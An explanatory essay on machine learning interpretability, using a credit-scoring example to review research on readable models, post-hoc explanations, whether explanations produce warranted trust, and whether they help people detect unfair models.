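# When machine learning models need to be interpretable, when they do not, and when explanations are withheld

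## What is interpretability, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a machine learning model reaches its outputs. These models influence who gets a loan and who gets bail, and many are too complicated for anyone to follow. Researchers, regulators and the people affected by the decisions have all asked for models they can understand, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues used a language model to survey 617 papers on the subject from three leading machine learning conferences, and found that only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. Even basic terms have different meanings in different fields. Moshkovitz and colleagues use "explainability" for methods that probe a finished model, while Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in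 *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use it for connecting a model to what scientists already know.

### A lender's model

In 2018 Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, ran a public competition using the records of 10,459 homeowners who had applied for a line of credit secured on their homes. Each record contains 23 facts about the applicant, such as the average age of their accounts, and the outcome to predict, which is whether they fell 90 days behind on payments within two years. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020) built several models from these records in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*.

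Training a model means letting an algorithm adjust the numbers inside it until its predictions match the known outcomes as closely as possible. A model with enough adjustable numbers can do this by memorising the past cases, which doesn't help it predict the outcome for a new applicant. Bücker and colleagues therefore trained the models on 7,844 of the cases and compared them on the other 2,615.

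One of their models is a scorecard, the points table that is still standard in the industry. Every applicant starts with 385 points. An average account age under 59 months subtracts 13 points, and an average above 80 months adds 8. Applicants lose 13 points if they have drawn more than 59% of their available revolving credit and gain 8 if they have drawn less than 26%. Fourteen more inputs work the same way. Bücker and colleagues scaled the table so that 500 points mean odds of fifty to one against falling behind, and every 20 additional points double the odds. Paying a card balance down from 70% of the limit to 20% therefore adds 21 points, which slightly more than doubles the odds.

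Other kinds of model are much harder to read. XGBoost, a popular method, adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and a neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums. Chen, Lin and colleagues compared both with their own readable model, which combines ten small scorecards, in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021). With the same prepared inputs, the readable model classified 73.8% of held-out applicants correctly, XGBoost 73.2% and the best neural network 73.1%. These gaps are far smaller than the variation between batches of test cases, which was about two percentage points, so any reason to prefer one of the three must be something other than this score.

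### Readable models, black boxes and explanations after the fact

The scorecard is an inherently interpretable model, one simple or constrained enough for a person to read directly. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, build the constraint into training. The algorithm minimises the average error on past cases plus *C* times a penalty for being hard to read. The penalty might be the number of end points in a decision tree, and the developer picks *C* to set how much extra error to accept for a simpler tree. Such models can be very small. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes an entry to Fair Isaac's competition that consisted of two rules with three conditions each and reached 72% accuracy, against about 74% for the best model. The right constraint depends on the type of data. Using few inputs makes a loan model easier to read, but limiting an image classifier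 to five pixels would not make it easier to understand. According to Moshkovitz and colleagues, there is no known language model design that people can read directly.

A black-box model is one whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. The engineers of a large neural network can print out every number in it and still not know why it produced a given output. Fair Isaac's credit scoring model is a black box because of secrecy. The company tells the public that payment history makes up 35% of a FICO score, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, and new credit and credit mix 10% each, but it does not publish the calculation. Yet Lipton pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that the company's own technical report describes training credit models by logistic regression, the same simple method behind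 Bücker and colleagues' scorecard. The company can therefore probably read its model without much trouble, while applicants cannot. Publishing a secret model would end this kind of opacity, but publishing a large neural network would do almost nothing to make it understandable. Gambhir and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a model they have no access to, however simple it is.

An explanation is a statement to a person about why a model produced an output, or about how the model works in general. With a scorecard, the explanation can be read from the table. A black box needs a separate method to produce an explanation afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, divides the model's output among the inputs. It fixes an input at the applicant's actual value, measures the average change in the output, and repeats this with every combination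 of the other inputs. Counterfactual methods look for the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the decision.

A post-hoc explanation may not match what the model computed. Lipton describes a game-playing system in which one model selected the moves and a second, trained on human players' explanations, supplied the reasons. Those reasons could sound plausible but have little to do with the moves. Chen and colleagues give an example from credit scoring. A credit agency may tell a customer that low credit usage is good, "the lower the better", and also that having fewer than five open accounts looks risky. The customer could follow both messages by opening more accounts and barely using them, but cannot tell from the messages whether doing so would raise their score. Because of such problems, Rudin and colleagues prefer readable models wherever the stakes are high.

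Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A rejected applicant wants the reasons for one rejection, while an auditor looking for discrimination needs the patterns across all applicants. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls these local and global interpretability. A scorecard provides both, but with a complex model, explaining one decision can reveal very little about the others. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for tabular data. Suppose an applicant knows only that the bank uses some decision tree, of any size. The rejection rules out every tree that would have accepted this applicant, and a SHAP explanation rules out every tree that would have given different SHAP values. The remaining trees can still divide a random sample of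 other applicants in all the ways that were possible before the explanation, so the applicant can conclude nothing about how the bank's model treats anyone else. If the applicant also knows that the tree is shallow, the same explanation does narrow the possibilities. Even when an explanation doesn't let its recipient safely conclude anything about other cases, it might still give an engineer a useful hint about a bug.

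### Three senses of transparency

Lipton distinguishes three senses in which a model can be readable. *Simulatability* means that a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that each input, number and calculation has a meaning that someone could put into words. *Algorithmic transparency* means that people understand how the training procedure behaves and can prove, for example, that it will always settle on a single solution.

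The lender's scorecard does well on all of these, but it is not fully decomposable. One of its inputs, an "external risk estimate", is itself a summary of other risk markers. A reader can see that a low estimate lowers the score by 11 points, but not what went into the estimate.

Lipton argued mainly against the belief that linear models, which add up weighted inputs much as a scorecard does, are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model with a very large number of inputs fails the simulatability test because no one can work through it in reasonable time, while a compact neural network may pass. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) similarly notes that a rule list fails if it is too long, while a network with a single unit passes. Linear models can also fail the decomposability test, since they often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy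 of neural networks, and the weights on those inputs may mean nothing to anybody. Even the weight on a plain input can mislead. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on flu vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and immune deficiency. Linear models do have a clear advantage in algorithmic transparency, since no comparable guarantees exist for training deep networks. Lipton adds that human beings have none of these three properties.

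Ten years later, researchers still sort models this way. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, limit the depth of the decision trees in their benchmark to keep them simulatable. But they use "algorithmic transparency" to mean an open path from input to output, which is not what Lipton meant. Lipton's advice that any claim of interpretability should come with a definition still seems necessary.

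### The incompleteness argument

Why should anyone want to understand a model that already predicts well? Doshi-Velez and Kim answer that people ask for explanations when the formal statement of the problem leaves out something they want. They call this gap incompleteness. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Developers train and test a model against a measure they can compute, such as the share of held-out cases it classifies correctly.
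2. The people who rely on the model usually want more than this. A lender wants its money back and is also under a duty not to discriminate, to take an example from the textbook chapter *Importance of Interpretability*.
3. Some of these further wants resist full statement. Nobody can list every route by which a credit model might come to discriminate.
4. Training cannot aim at a requirement that nobody has stated, and a test score gives no assurance about it.
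5. A person who can see how the model reaches its outputs can check that reasoning against the requirement directly.

If developers could state everything they wanted from a model, they could train and test for it and would not need explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that research on privacy and some kinds of fairness flourished without interpretability once researchers had formal definitions. They also consider interpretability unnecessary when a model's errors have no serious consequences, or when people have already studied and validated the problem thoroughly. Lipton argues similarly that computing a test score takes only predictions and true outcomes, so anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something that those two do not provide.

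Bücker and colleagues describe a trap in lending. Banks tend to ask for a second debtor when the applicant alone looks too weak. In past records, loans with two debtors may therefore go bad more often, and a model built from those records will raise an applicant's score when the second debtor drops out. This is absurd for the bank, but the pattern is in the records, so using it improves the model's performance on held-out cases from the same source. A credit officer who reads the scorecard can spot the problem from the sign of one number.

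Doshi-Velez and Kim list five situations in which they expect such gaps. In science the goal is knowledge, which nobody can state as a formula, so researchers ask for explanations they can turn into knowledge. In safety, engineers can almost never test a complex system on every situation it will meet. In ethics, a notion of fairness may be too abstract to write into a program, and some biases are noticed only afterwards, as when researchers found gender stereotypes in numerical representations of words. Objectives can also be mismatched. For example, a clinical system might optimise for cholesterol control and ignore whether patients will stick to the treatment. The fifth situation is a trade-off between goals such as privacy and accuracy. It differs slightly from the others because each goal may be completely defined, but nobody has specified how much of one to give up for the other.

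Incompleteness is different from measurable uncertainty. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of the latter is an estimate of a missile's position, which may be imprecise, but by an amount that engineers can calculate and reason about. The lender also has measurable uncertainty. If a model is right on 73% of 2,615 held-out cases, a standard calculation puts its accuracy on similar applicants within about two percentage points of that figure. But Chen and colleagues note that Fair Isaac's records cover only people whom some earlier screening had marked as at risk of default, and that the data came without the screening rule. The margin of error does not cover how the model would perform on everyone else, and more records of the same kind would not help.

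This is a persuasive account of why people want explanations, but it does much less to show that explanations give them what they want. The last step works only if the explanation matches what the model computed and the reader would recognise a fault on seeing it. Doshi-Velez and Kim present explanations as one way among others to make the gaps visible. Lipton mentions another approach, building a measure that leaves less out.

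People want explanations largely for trust, fairness, causal knowledge and accountability. They want to know whether they can rely on a model outside the test, whether it treats groups of people differently without good reason, and what would happen in the world if one of its inputs changed. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 59% named trust as a goal of their explanations and the same share named understanding patterns in data, while only 9% mentioned complying with regulations. Accountability matters more to the people affected by a decision, who want to be able to challenge it. Lipton thought an explanation could help them only if it made falsifiable claims and there was a way to change the decision when those claims were shown to be false.

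## Does understanding a model lead people to trust it when they should?

"Trust" covers several attitudes to a model. A loan officer may believe a credit model is accurate, feel at ease with it, or be willing to let it decide without supervision. Lipton argued that interpretability matters differently for each.

If trust is just confidence that a model will perform well, good test results are enough, and nobody needs to know how the model works. Trust can also mean feeling at ease with a model, and people might feel more at ease with one they understand even when understanding it has no practical use. If trust means being willing to hand over control, it is harder to decide from a test score, because it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many.

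Suppose a bank officer and a model each judge 85 of 100 applications correctly. If they get the same 15 wrong, the bank loses no accuracy by letting the model decide alone. If their mistakes don't overlap, an officer who always knew when to overrule the model could get all 100 right. The model's test score is 85% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the officer could improve on the model's decisions.

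This doesn't by itself show that anyone must understand the model. The bank could give its officers the same held-out applications and count how often their errors coincide with the model's. The count would show how much a good supervisor could add, but not whether the model is wrong about a particular applicant. To judge that, the officer needs some sign that separates the model's good answers from its bad ones, and people hope that explanations will provide it.

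### Warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example of what such a sign could do. A model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly only half the time, no better overall than a coin toss, can become useful without becoming more accurate if an explanation shows that it is usually right about one group of applicants. An officer can then rely on it for that group and ignore it for everyone else.

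In their account, people always trust a model to do something in particular, such as to predict correctly or not to discriminate by race. They trust it if they believe it can do this and accept the risk that it will fail. The trust is *warranted* if the model's actual capability causes it, so that changing the capability could change the trust. If an officer trusts a credit model because its screens look professional, the trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent, because the officer would also trust a worse model with the same screens.

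Warranted trust can come from a model's reasoning or from its record, much as a patient may trust a doctor who cites respected studies or has a long history of correct diagnoses. A model's reasoning justifies trust only if the person understands how the model actually reached its output, and if that reasoning matches what the person already considers good reasoning about the task. Someone with no idea of what good reasoning about the task looks like has no such basis for trusting even a small decision tree. A model's record justifies trust only if the test cases resemble the cases the model will be used on.

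Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring how much people trust a model, making the model better or worse, and then measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Asking people whether they trust a model cannot show how much of their trust is warranted. They also cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust. Other researchers have tested whether people who receive explanations rely on a model more when it is right than when it is wrong.

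### Seeing the weights and missing the error

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated what flats in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, with help from a linear model that used either two or eight facts about each flat. Some could see the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same whether or not participants could see the weights, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

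In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they had understood it. On ordinary flats, though, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. They would have done better by following it, since the model was more accurate than they were. They reported slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but a second experiment found no significant difference in reported confidence.

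The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. Participants with no model gave lower estimates than those who had seen the prediction. Among those who had seen it, people who could also see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated figure than people who could not. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, produced the same result.

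In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, attributed this to a false sense of trust. On this view, people believed the readable model because they could see how it worked, and stayed suspicious of the black box. The two later experiments point more towards distraction. In one, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting its error. In the other, 800 participants again judged flats with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and half saw a red message about the odd combination. People with the readable model again corrected the error less when there was no message, but the researchers found no significant difference when there was one. People reading the weights had apparently overlooked the bathrooms. If so, a lender could avoid much of the harm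 by flagging unusual applications, or by asking officers for their own estimate before showing them the model's.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had designed the three-bathroom flat after reading the model's weights and seeing that it overvalued bathrooms. The readable model therefore helped them find a serious error, but they were specialists looking for a general fault. The participants were lay people judging one flat after another, which is more like a loan officer's work.

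Explanations can also lead people to distrust an accurate model. Shah gives the example of a hospital model that predicts deaths partly from visits by a priest. Clinicians who learn how it works might needlessly dismiss it.

### Persuasive explanations of wrong advice

Many earlier experiments had found that explanations made people more accurate when an AI advised them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in nearly all of these experiments, the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. Participants in such an experiment can raise their score by accepting more of the AI's advice, whether or not it is right, so a higher score doesn't show that they have learned when to accept it.

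Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance exam. They chose cases on which an AI was about as accurate as people. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Some participants saw its recommendation and a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in a review or a short argument for an answer.

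On the beer reviews, unassisted people were right 82% of the time. With the AI's recommendation and confidence score, they were right 89% of the time, better than the AI alone. When they were also given an explanation, they were right 88% of the time, which is not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

Two effects nearly cancel in these averages. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was good, so the extra reliance was not warranted.

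When the AI was wrong about a book review, by contrast, people who saw its explanation did 5% better than those who saw only the confidence score. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that most people could judge correctly without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also tried adding an argument for the AI's second-choice answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. People who doubted a recommendation still had to solve the problem themselves, and the second argument may not have helped them do that.

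The researchers wrote the explanations for the logic questions themselves, including plausible arguments for wrong answers, because no automated method at the time could write reasonable ones. Language models now produce plausible arguments with almost any answer they give. The experiment suggests that a well-written justification can do harm when the answer is wrong, but its participants could not ask follow-up questions as chatbot users can.

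### Pooled results and the role of feedback

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference to either comparison, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers focus elsewhere.

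Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people sorting bird images scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI. If they are right, a loan officer's knowledge of lending may do more than any explanation of the model to help the officer trust it when that is warranted.

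Explanations could help in some conditions and harm in others even if their average effect is near zero. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the same studies to look for such conditions. They recorded whether participants were told the correct answer after each case, which happened in only 10 of the 74 papers. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the human–AI combination did 0.31 worse than the better of the two alone. When they had both, it did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

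This is a plausible revision of the earlier result, but it rests on a correlation. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every review whether they had been right, and people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, whether or not they saw explanations. These results fit the pattern that Berger and colleagues found, but they don't suggest that explanations were responsible for it.

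Feedback is also scarce in lending. An officer may wait two years to learn whether a borrower falls behind, and never learns how a rejected applicant would have done.

### When people can check the answer

Defenders of explanations can reply that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. Checking is worthwhile if the effort it takes is worth less than *p* × *d* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, and *L* is the loss this would prevent. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, *p* was 16% and each right answer earned five cents. Even a perfect check was therefore worth only 0.8 cents, excluding bonuses for high overall scores, and judging a review took about 17 seconds. An explanation can make checking quicker or more likely to reveal an error. Highlighting only the words that favour the AI's answer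 may make a review quicker to judge, but it can also draw attention away from the evidence against that answer.

Some of the experimental results fit this account. Most people could see the AI's mistakes on book reviews for themselves, and the red message about bathrooms pointed to a fact that participants could verify at a glance, so people did not have to take the model's reasoning on faith in either case.

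If a scorecard subtracts points because an applicant's accounts are too new, a loan officer can quickly check the age of the accounts in the file. But this doesn't confirm the model's prediction, which the officer still has to trust because nobody can yet know whether the applicant will repay. People hardly need trust when a check is easy and conclusive, because trust in Jacovi and colleagues' sense requires some risk.

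### An explained court ruling

People who receive an unfavourable decision often have less chance to check it than the people who made it. In an experiment announced in November 2026 in ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third read no explanation.

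On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. Statistically, feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

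An explanation that discourages appeals is useful when the ruling is right, because the loser accepts it more readily and the court hears fewer hopeless appeals. But an appeal may be the only way to correct a wrong ruling, so discouraging one makes the mistake more likely to stand. ResponseSource describes no comparison between correct and incorrect rulings, so the reported figures cannot show that the added trust was warranted.

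The general explanation of how the AI works lowered the intention to appeal this particular ruling by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 points for an explanation of the recommendation itself. This is a reason for doubt, because the general explanation would be the same for every ruling the AI assisted and so cannot help anyone tell a sound ruling from an unsound one. It might, however, give people good grounds for trusting the court's procedure as a whole.

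Other experiments suggest that people's attitudes to automated decisions depend on more than accuracy. Pfeuffer and colleagues (2025) showed 929 people decisions by AI systems that allocated resources, and varied both the outcome and how transparent the system was. A favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of trust and perceived fairness. Everyone in the Dublin experiment had lost, so its results cannot show how the effect of an explanation compares with that of winning.

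*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) had people choose between hiring systems with different features. Offering an explanation raised the probability of choosing a system by 12.8 percentage points, and offering an appeal raised it by 15.6. People valued procedural features such as appeal about as much when the system made more errors. If they had wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more as errors increased.

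Respectful treatment is valuable in itself, and a court can offer it whether or not the ruling is correct. But the resulting trust is warranted only if explanations discourage appeals against sound rulings more than appeals against unsound ones. Researchers could test this by giving participants sound and unsound rulings with equally good explanations and comparing how many of each they wanted to appeal.

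## Can an explanation show whether a model is fair?

Many people want interpretable models so that they can check them for discrimination. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2023), Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues reviewed 175 articles that link explanations to fairness. Some treated understanding a model as necessary for fairness, and others as sufficient. Many did not specify the kind of fairness. Two invented lenders show how a model can be understandable without being fair, and vice versa.

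### Two lenders

The first lender's model can be stated in one sentence. It accepts applicants who have missed no payments in the past year and do not live in a postcode on its list of high-default areas. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and 80 in each group have missed no payments in the past year. Of the 80 in group A, 8 live in a listed postcode, compared with 40 of the 80 in group B. The lender therefore accepts 72 people from group A and 40 from group B.

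Anyone can follow this rule, and it never mentions the groups. But the gap depends on where the members of each group live, which the rule doesn't show. A reader who knows the city might suspect a problem, but would have to count to learn its size. After the count, the rule's simplicity makes the cause easy to find. Both groups do equally well on payment records, so the whole gap must come from the postcode list. The lender can check whether people with clean records in those areas default more often, and drop the list if they don't.

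The second lender uses a large neural network that nobody can interpret. An auditor takes 200 past borrowers who repaid in full, 100 from each group, and runs their original applications through the network. It refuses 10 of the good payers in group A and 30 in group B. If the auditor picked the borrowers at random, the true gap is probably between 9 and 31 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor has shown, without any explanation of the model, that it wrongly refuses good payers about three times as often in group B. A court might see this as grounds for ordering the lender to disclose more. Equal counts would have been evidence, also without an explanation, that the model wrongly refuses good payers equally often in both groups.

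The count does not show why the gap arises. The network may have learned to use postcodes, in which case the lender would need to remove an input. People in group B may have shorter credit histories, which give the model less information, and the lender would then need to collect more data. Or past staff may have recorded group B's late payments more strictly, and the lender would need to correct its records. The lender could also close the gap without knowing the cause, by accepting people from group B at a lower score. However, US law forbids lenders to consider characteristics such as gender, as Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) note in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*.

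The auditor's sample also leaves out everyone the lender turned away in the past. If staff used to be stricter with group B, the borrowers they accepted from that group may be unusually reliable, and the gap among all good payers could be larger or smaller than 20 points.

### What the fairness measures require

Statistical measures of fairness compare how a model treats different groups. These are the main ones, in terms of lending:

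| Measure | What should be equal across groups | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants accepted | Decisions and group labels |
| Equal opportunity | Share of good payers accepted | Decisions, group labels and repayment records |
| Equalised odds | Share of good payers accepted, and share of bad payers accepted | Decisions, group labels and repayment records |
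| Predictive parity | Share of accepted applicants who repay | Decisions, group labels and repayment records |

None of the four fairness measures requires looking inside the model. An auditor who has only the model's outputs and group labels can check demographic parity but not the other three. The first lender fails this check because it accepts people from group B at 56% of the rate for group A, and a ratio below 80% counts as evidence of adverse impact under US anti-discrimination law. The second lender fails on equal opportunity because it accepts 90% of good payers in one group and 70% in the other.

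Other measures concern individuals. *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) describes individual fairness as treating similar people similarly, which an auditor can test only after deciding what counts as similar. A model is counterfactually fair if its decision would be the same had the applicant belonged to another group. To test this, an auditor has to run the model on altered applications and decide whether, for example, someone from another group would also have had a different postcode.

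*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have proposed more than fifty fairness measures, many of which conflict. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, and 50 of 100 in group B. A perfect model would accept exactly those people. This would satisfy equal opportunity but not a measure that requires equal acceptance rates, because group B's rate would be only 63% of group A's. Understanding the model does not settle which measure matters, so people have to decide.

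A reader also cannot judge these measures from the weight a model gives a sensitive input. Deck and colleagues criticise articles that treat a low weight on gender as proof of demographic parity. Other inputs may carry the same information, as the first lender's postcodes do. And if the groups repay at different rates, a model may have to use group membership to accept an equal share of each group.

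### What simplicity can cost

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that, under certain assumptions, simplifying a model makes it both less accurate and less equitable.

In this setting, two applicants with the same facts are equally good candidates, whichever group they belong to. One group is disadvantaged because fewer of its members have the facts that make a good candidate. More precisely, the better a combination of facts, the higher the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants who have it. The proof also assumes that different sets of applicants never happen to have exactly the same average quality.

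Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a model simple if it groups applicants by some facts about them, ignores the rest, and gives everyone in a group the group's average score. Short decision trees do this, as do models that leave out inputs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a model by its efficiency, meaning the average quality of the people it accepts, and its equity, meaning the share of those people who come from the disadvantaged group.

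Here is a small lending example along the lines of theirs, in which group B is disadvantaged:

| Applicant's facts | Chance of repaying | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long account history and low card use | 90% | 40 | 10 |
| Long account history only | 70% | 30 | 20 |
| Low card use only | 50% | 20 | 30 |
| Neither | 30% | 10 | 40 |

Suppose the lender has money for 50 loans and looks only at account history. A hundred people have a long history, so it picks 50 of them at random. On average 40 will repay, and 15 will come from group B.

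Now suppose the lender first lends to the ten people in group B who have both good facts, and then picks the other 40 at random from everyone else with a long history. On average, 40.6 of the 50 will repay and 18.9 will come from group B, so the lender does better on both measures. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that every simple model has an alternative like this. The alternative is never worse on either measure, however many people the lender accepts, and it is better on both for some number of loans.

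The rule that improved both measures put people from group B ahead of equally good candidates from group A. The most accurate model, which ranks everyone by both facts, would instead give all 50 loans to people who have both. Of these, 45 would repay, but only 10 would come from group B. Kleinberg and Mullainathan defend allowing a rule to favor one group, partly because the groups might be, for example, people from richer and poorer areas, and institutions often take such disadvantages into account. In this example, no rule that ignores group membership can beat the simple model on both measures, because the better a combination of facts is, the fewer people in group B have it. The theorem is therefore less useful to a lender that is not allowed to use group membership.

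Their second result does apply to such a lender. Among people with a long account history, 81% of group A and 77% of group B would repay. The difference arises because more of those in group A also have low card use, which the simple model ignores. A lender that cares only about repayment therefore has a reason to prefer group A. If it considered both account history and card use, group membership would add no information about repayment. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial gaps in employers' callbacks grew after local rules stopped employers from asking about criminal records.

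The theorem shows that a better rule exists, but not that any particular black box is better. Ferry and colleagues describe an experiment that varied the number of inputs a model used. The effect on fairness depended on the data, especially on how closely the sensitive characteristic was correlated with the other inputs and with the outcome.

### Explanations as a fairness check

Goyal and colleagues tested whether people could spot bias in a lending model. They asked 350 people to predict whether applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead, and their model marked down women's colleges. Explanations of how much each input counted helped people recognise the bias when they saw gender, but not when they saw the university. In both cases, people who saw explanations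 accepted fewer women.

The researchers then told participants that the model had failed the 80% test, and that models can discriminate indirectly. Among people using the university model, those who had explanations became more likely to call it unfair, and their decisions became more equal. Those without explanations did not make significantly more equal decisions, even when they also learned which colleges were associated with women. Giving people both a measured gap and an explanation may therefore help them recognize and reduce unfairness more than giving them either alone.

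An explanation can also change how fair a model seems, even when its decisions stay the same. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to judge from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a teacher. An AI gave every participant the same recommendations, and its mistakes followed gender stereotypes. Some participants saw explanations that highlighted words about the job, such as "research", while others saw explanations that highlighted words associated with gender. The first group rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 and the second at 2.54.

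Participants who saw the gendered words may have been right to be suspicious. They were asked about the AI's procedures, and someone can reasonably object to a model that judges people by such words even if its results are equal. But they overruled the model more often whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate than people without explanations. One gender gap did shrink, because they overruled many recommendations that a woman was a teacher. Without explanations, the rate at which participants mistook professors for teachers was 19.3 percentage points higher for women than for men. With the gendered words highlighted, the difference was 9.7 points. When the explanation highlighted words about the job, the gap widened.

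More information about a model can make its bias harder to notice. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), Correll, Havens and Nourani showed 83 people a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Nobody worked out exactly how the model made its predictions, but 12 of the 28 people who received the least information noticed a problem with race or gender. People who received more explanatory material, all of it accurate, noticed a problem less often. Those who received the most agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the others. People with the least information also rated the model as less fair across races, but ratings of gender bias did not differ significantly between the groups.

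A post-hoc explanation can make an unfair model look fair. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that post-hoc methods with only black-box access to a model cannot reliably certify that it is fair.

Showing people the outcomes directly might work better. Verheyden and colleagues gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard with four fairness measures for a system that recommends jobs. Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic they had chosen. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the characteristic, such as gender, instead of a group. Participants who spent longer on the task were more likely to answer correctly, but those who understood the measures better were not. The dashboard displayed which groups scored worst, so participants could find the answer without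 knowing what the scores meant. They would probably need to understand the scores to choose between conflicting measures.

It is less clear that such displays make people's own decisions fairer. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to decide parole cases alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The average gap between participants' accuracy on Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points when they worked alone, 17 with advice and 11 with the chart as well. But they made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Unbiased people with the participants' 60% accuracy would show average gaps of roughly 27, 19 and 14 points. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation beforehand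 that the different numbers of decisions would not matter, but these figures suggest that the differences could account for most of the improvement.

### Problems nobody thought to measure

Defenders of readable models can reply that an auditor must first choose which groups to compare. Suppose a scorecard subtracts points for any gap in employment longer than six months. An auditor who compares men with women, and one ethnic group with another, may find nothing wrong. Someone reading the scorecard might realise that it penalises people who have been seriously ill, a group for which the lender has no labels. The auditor could then collect those labels and measure the effect.

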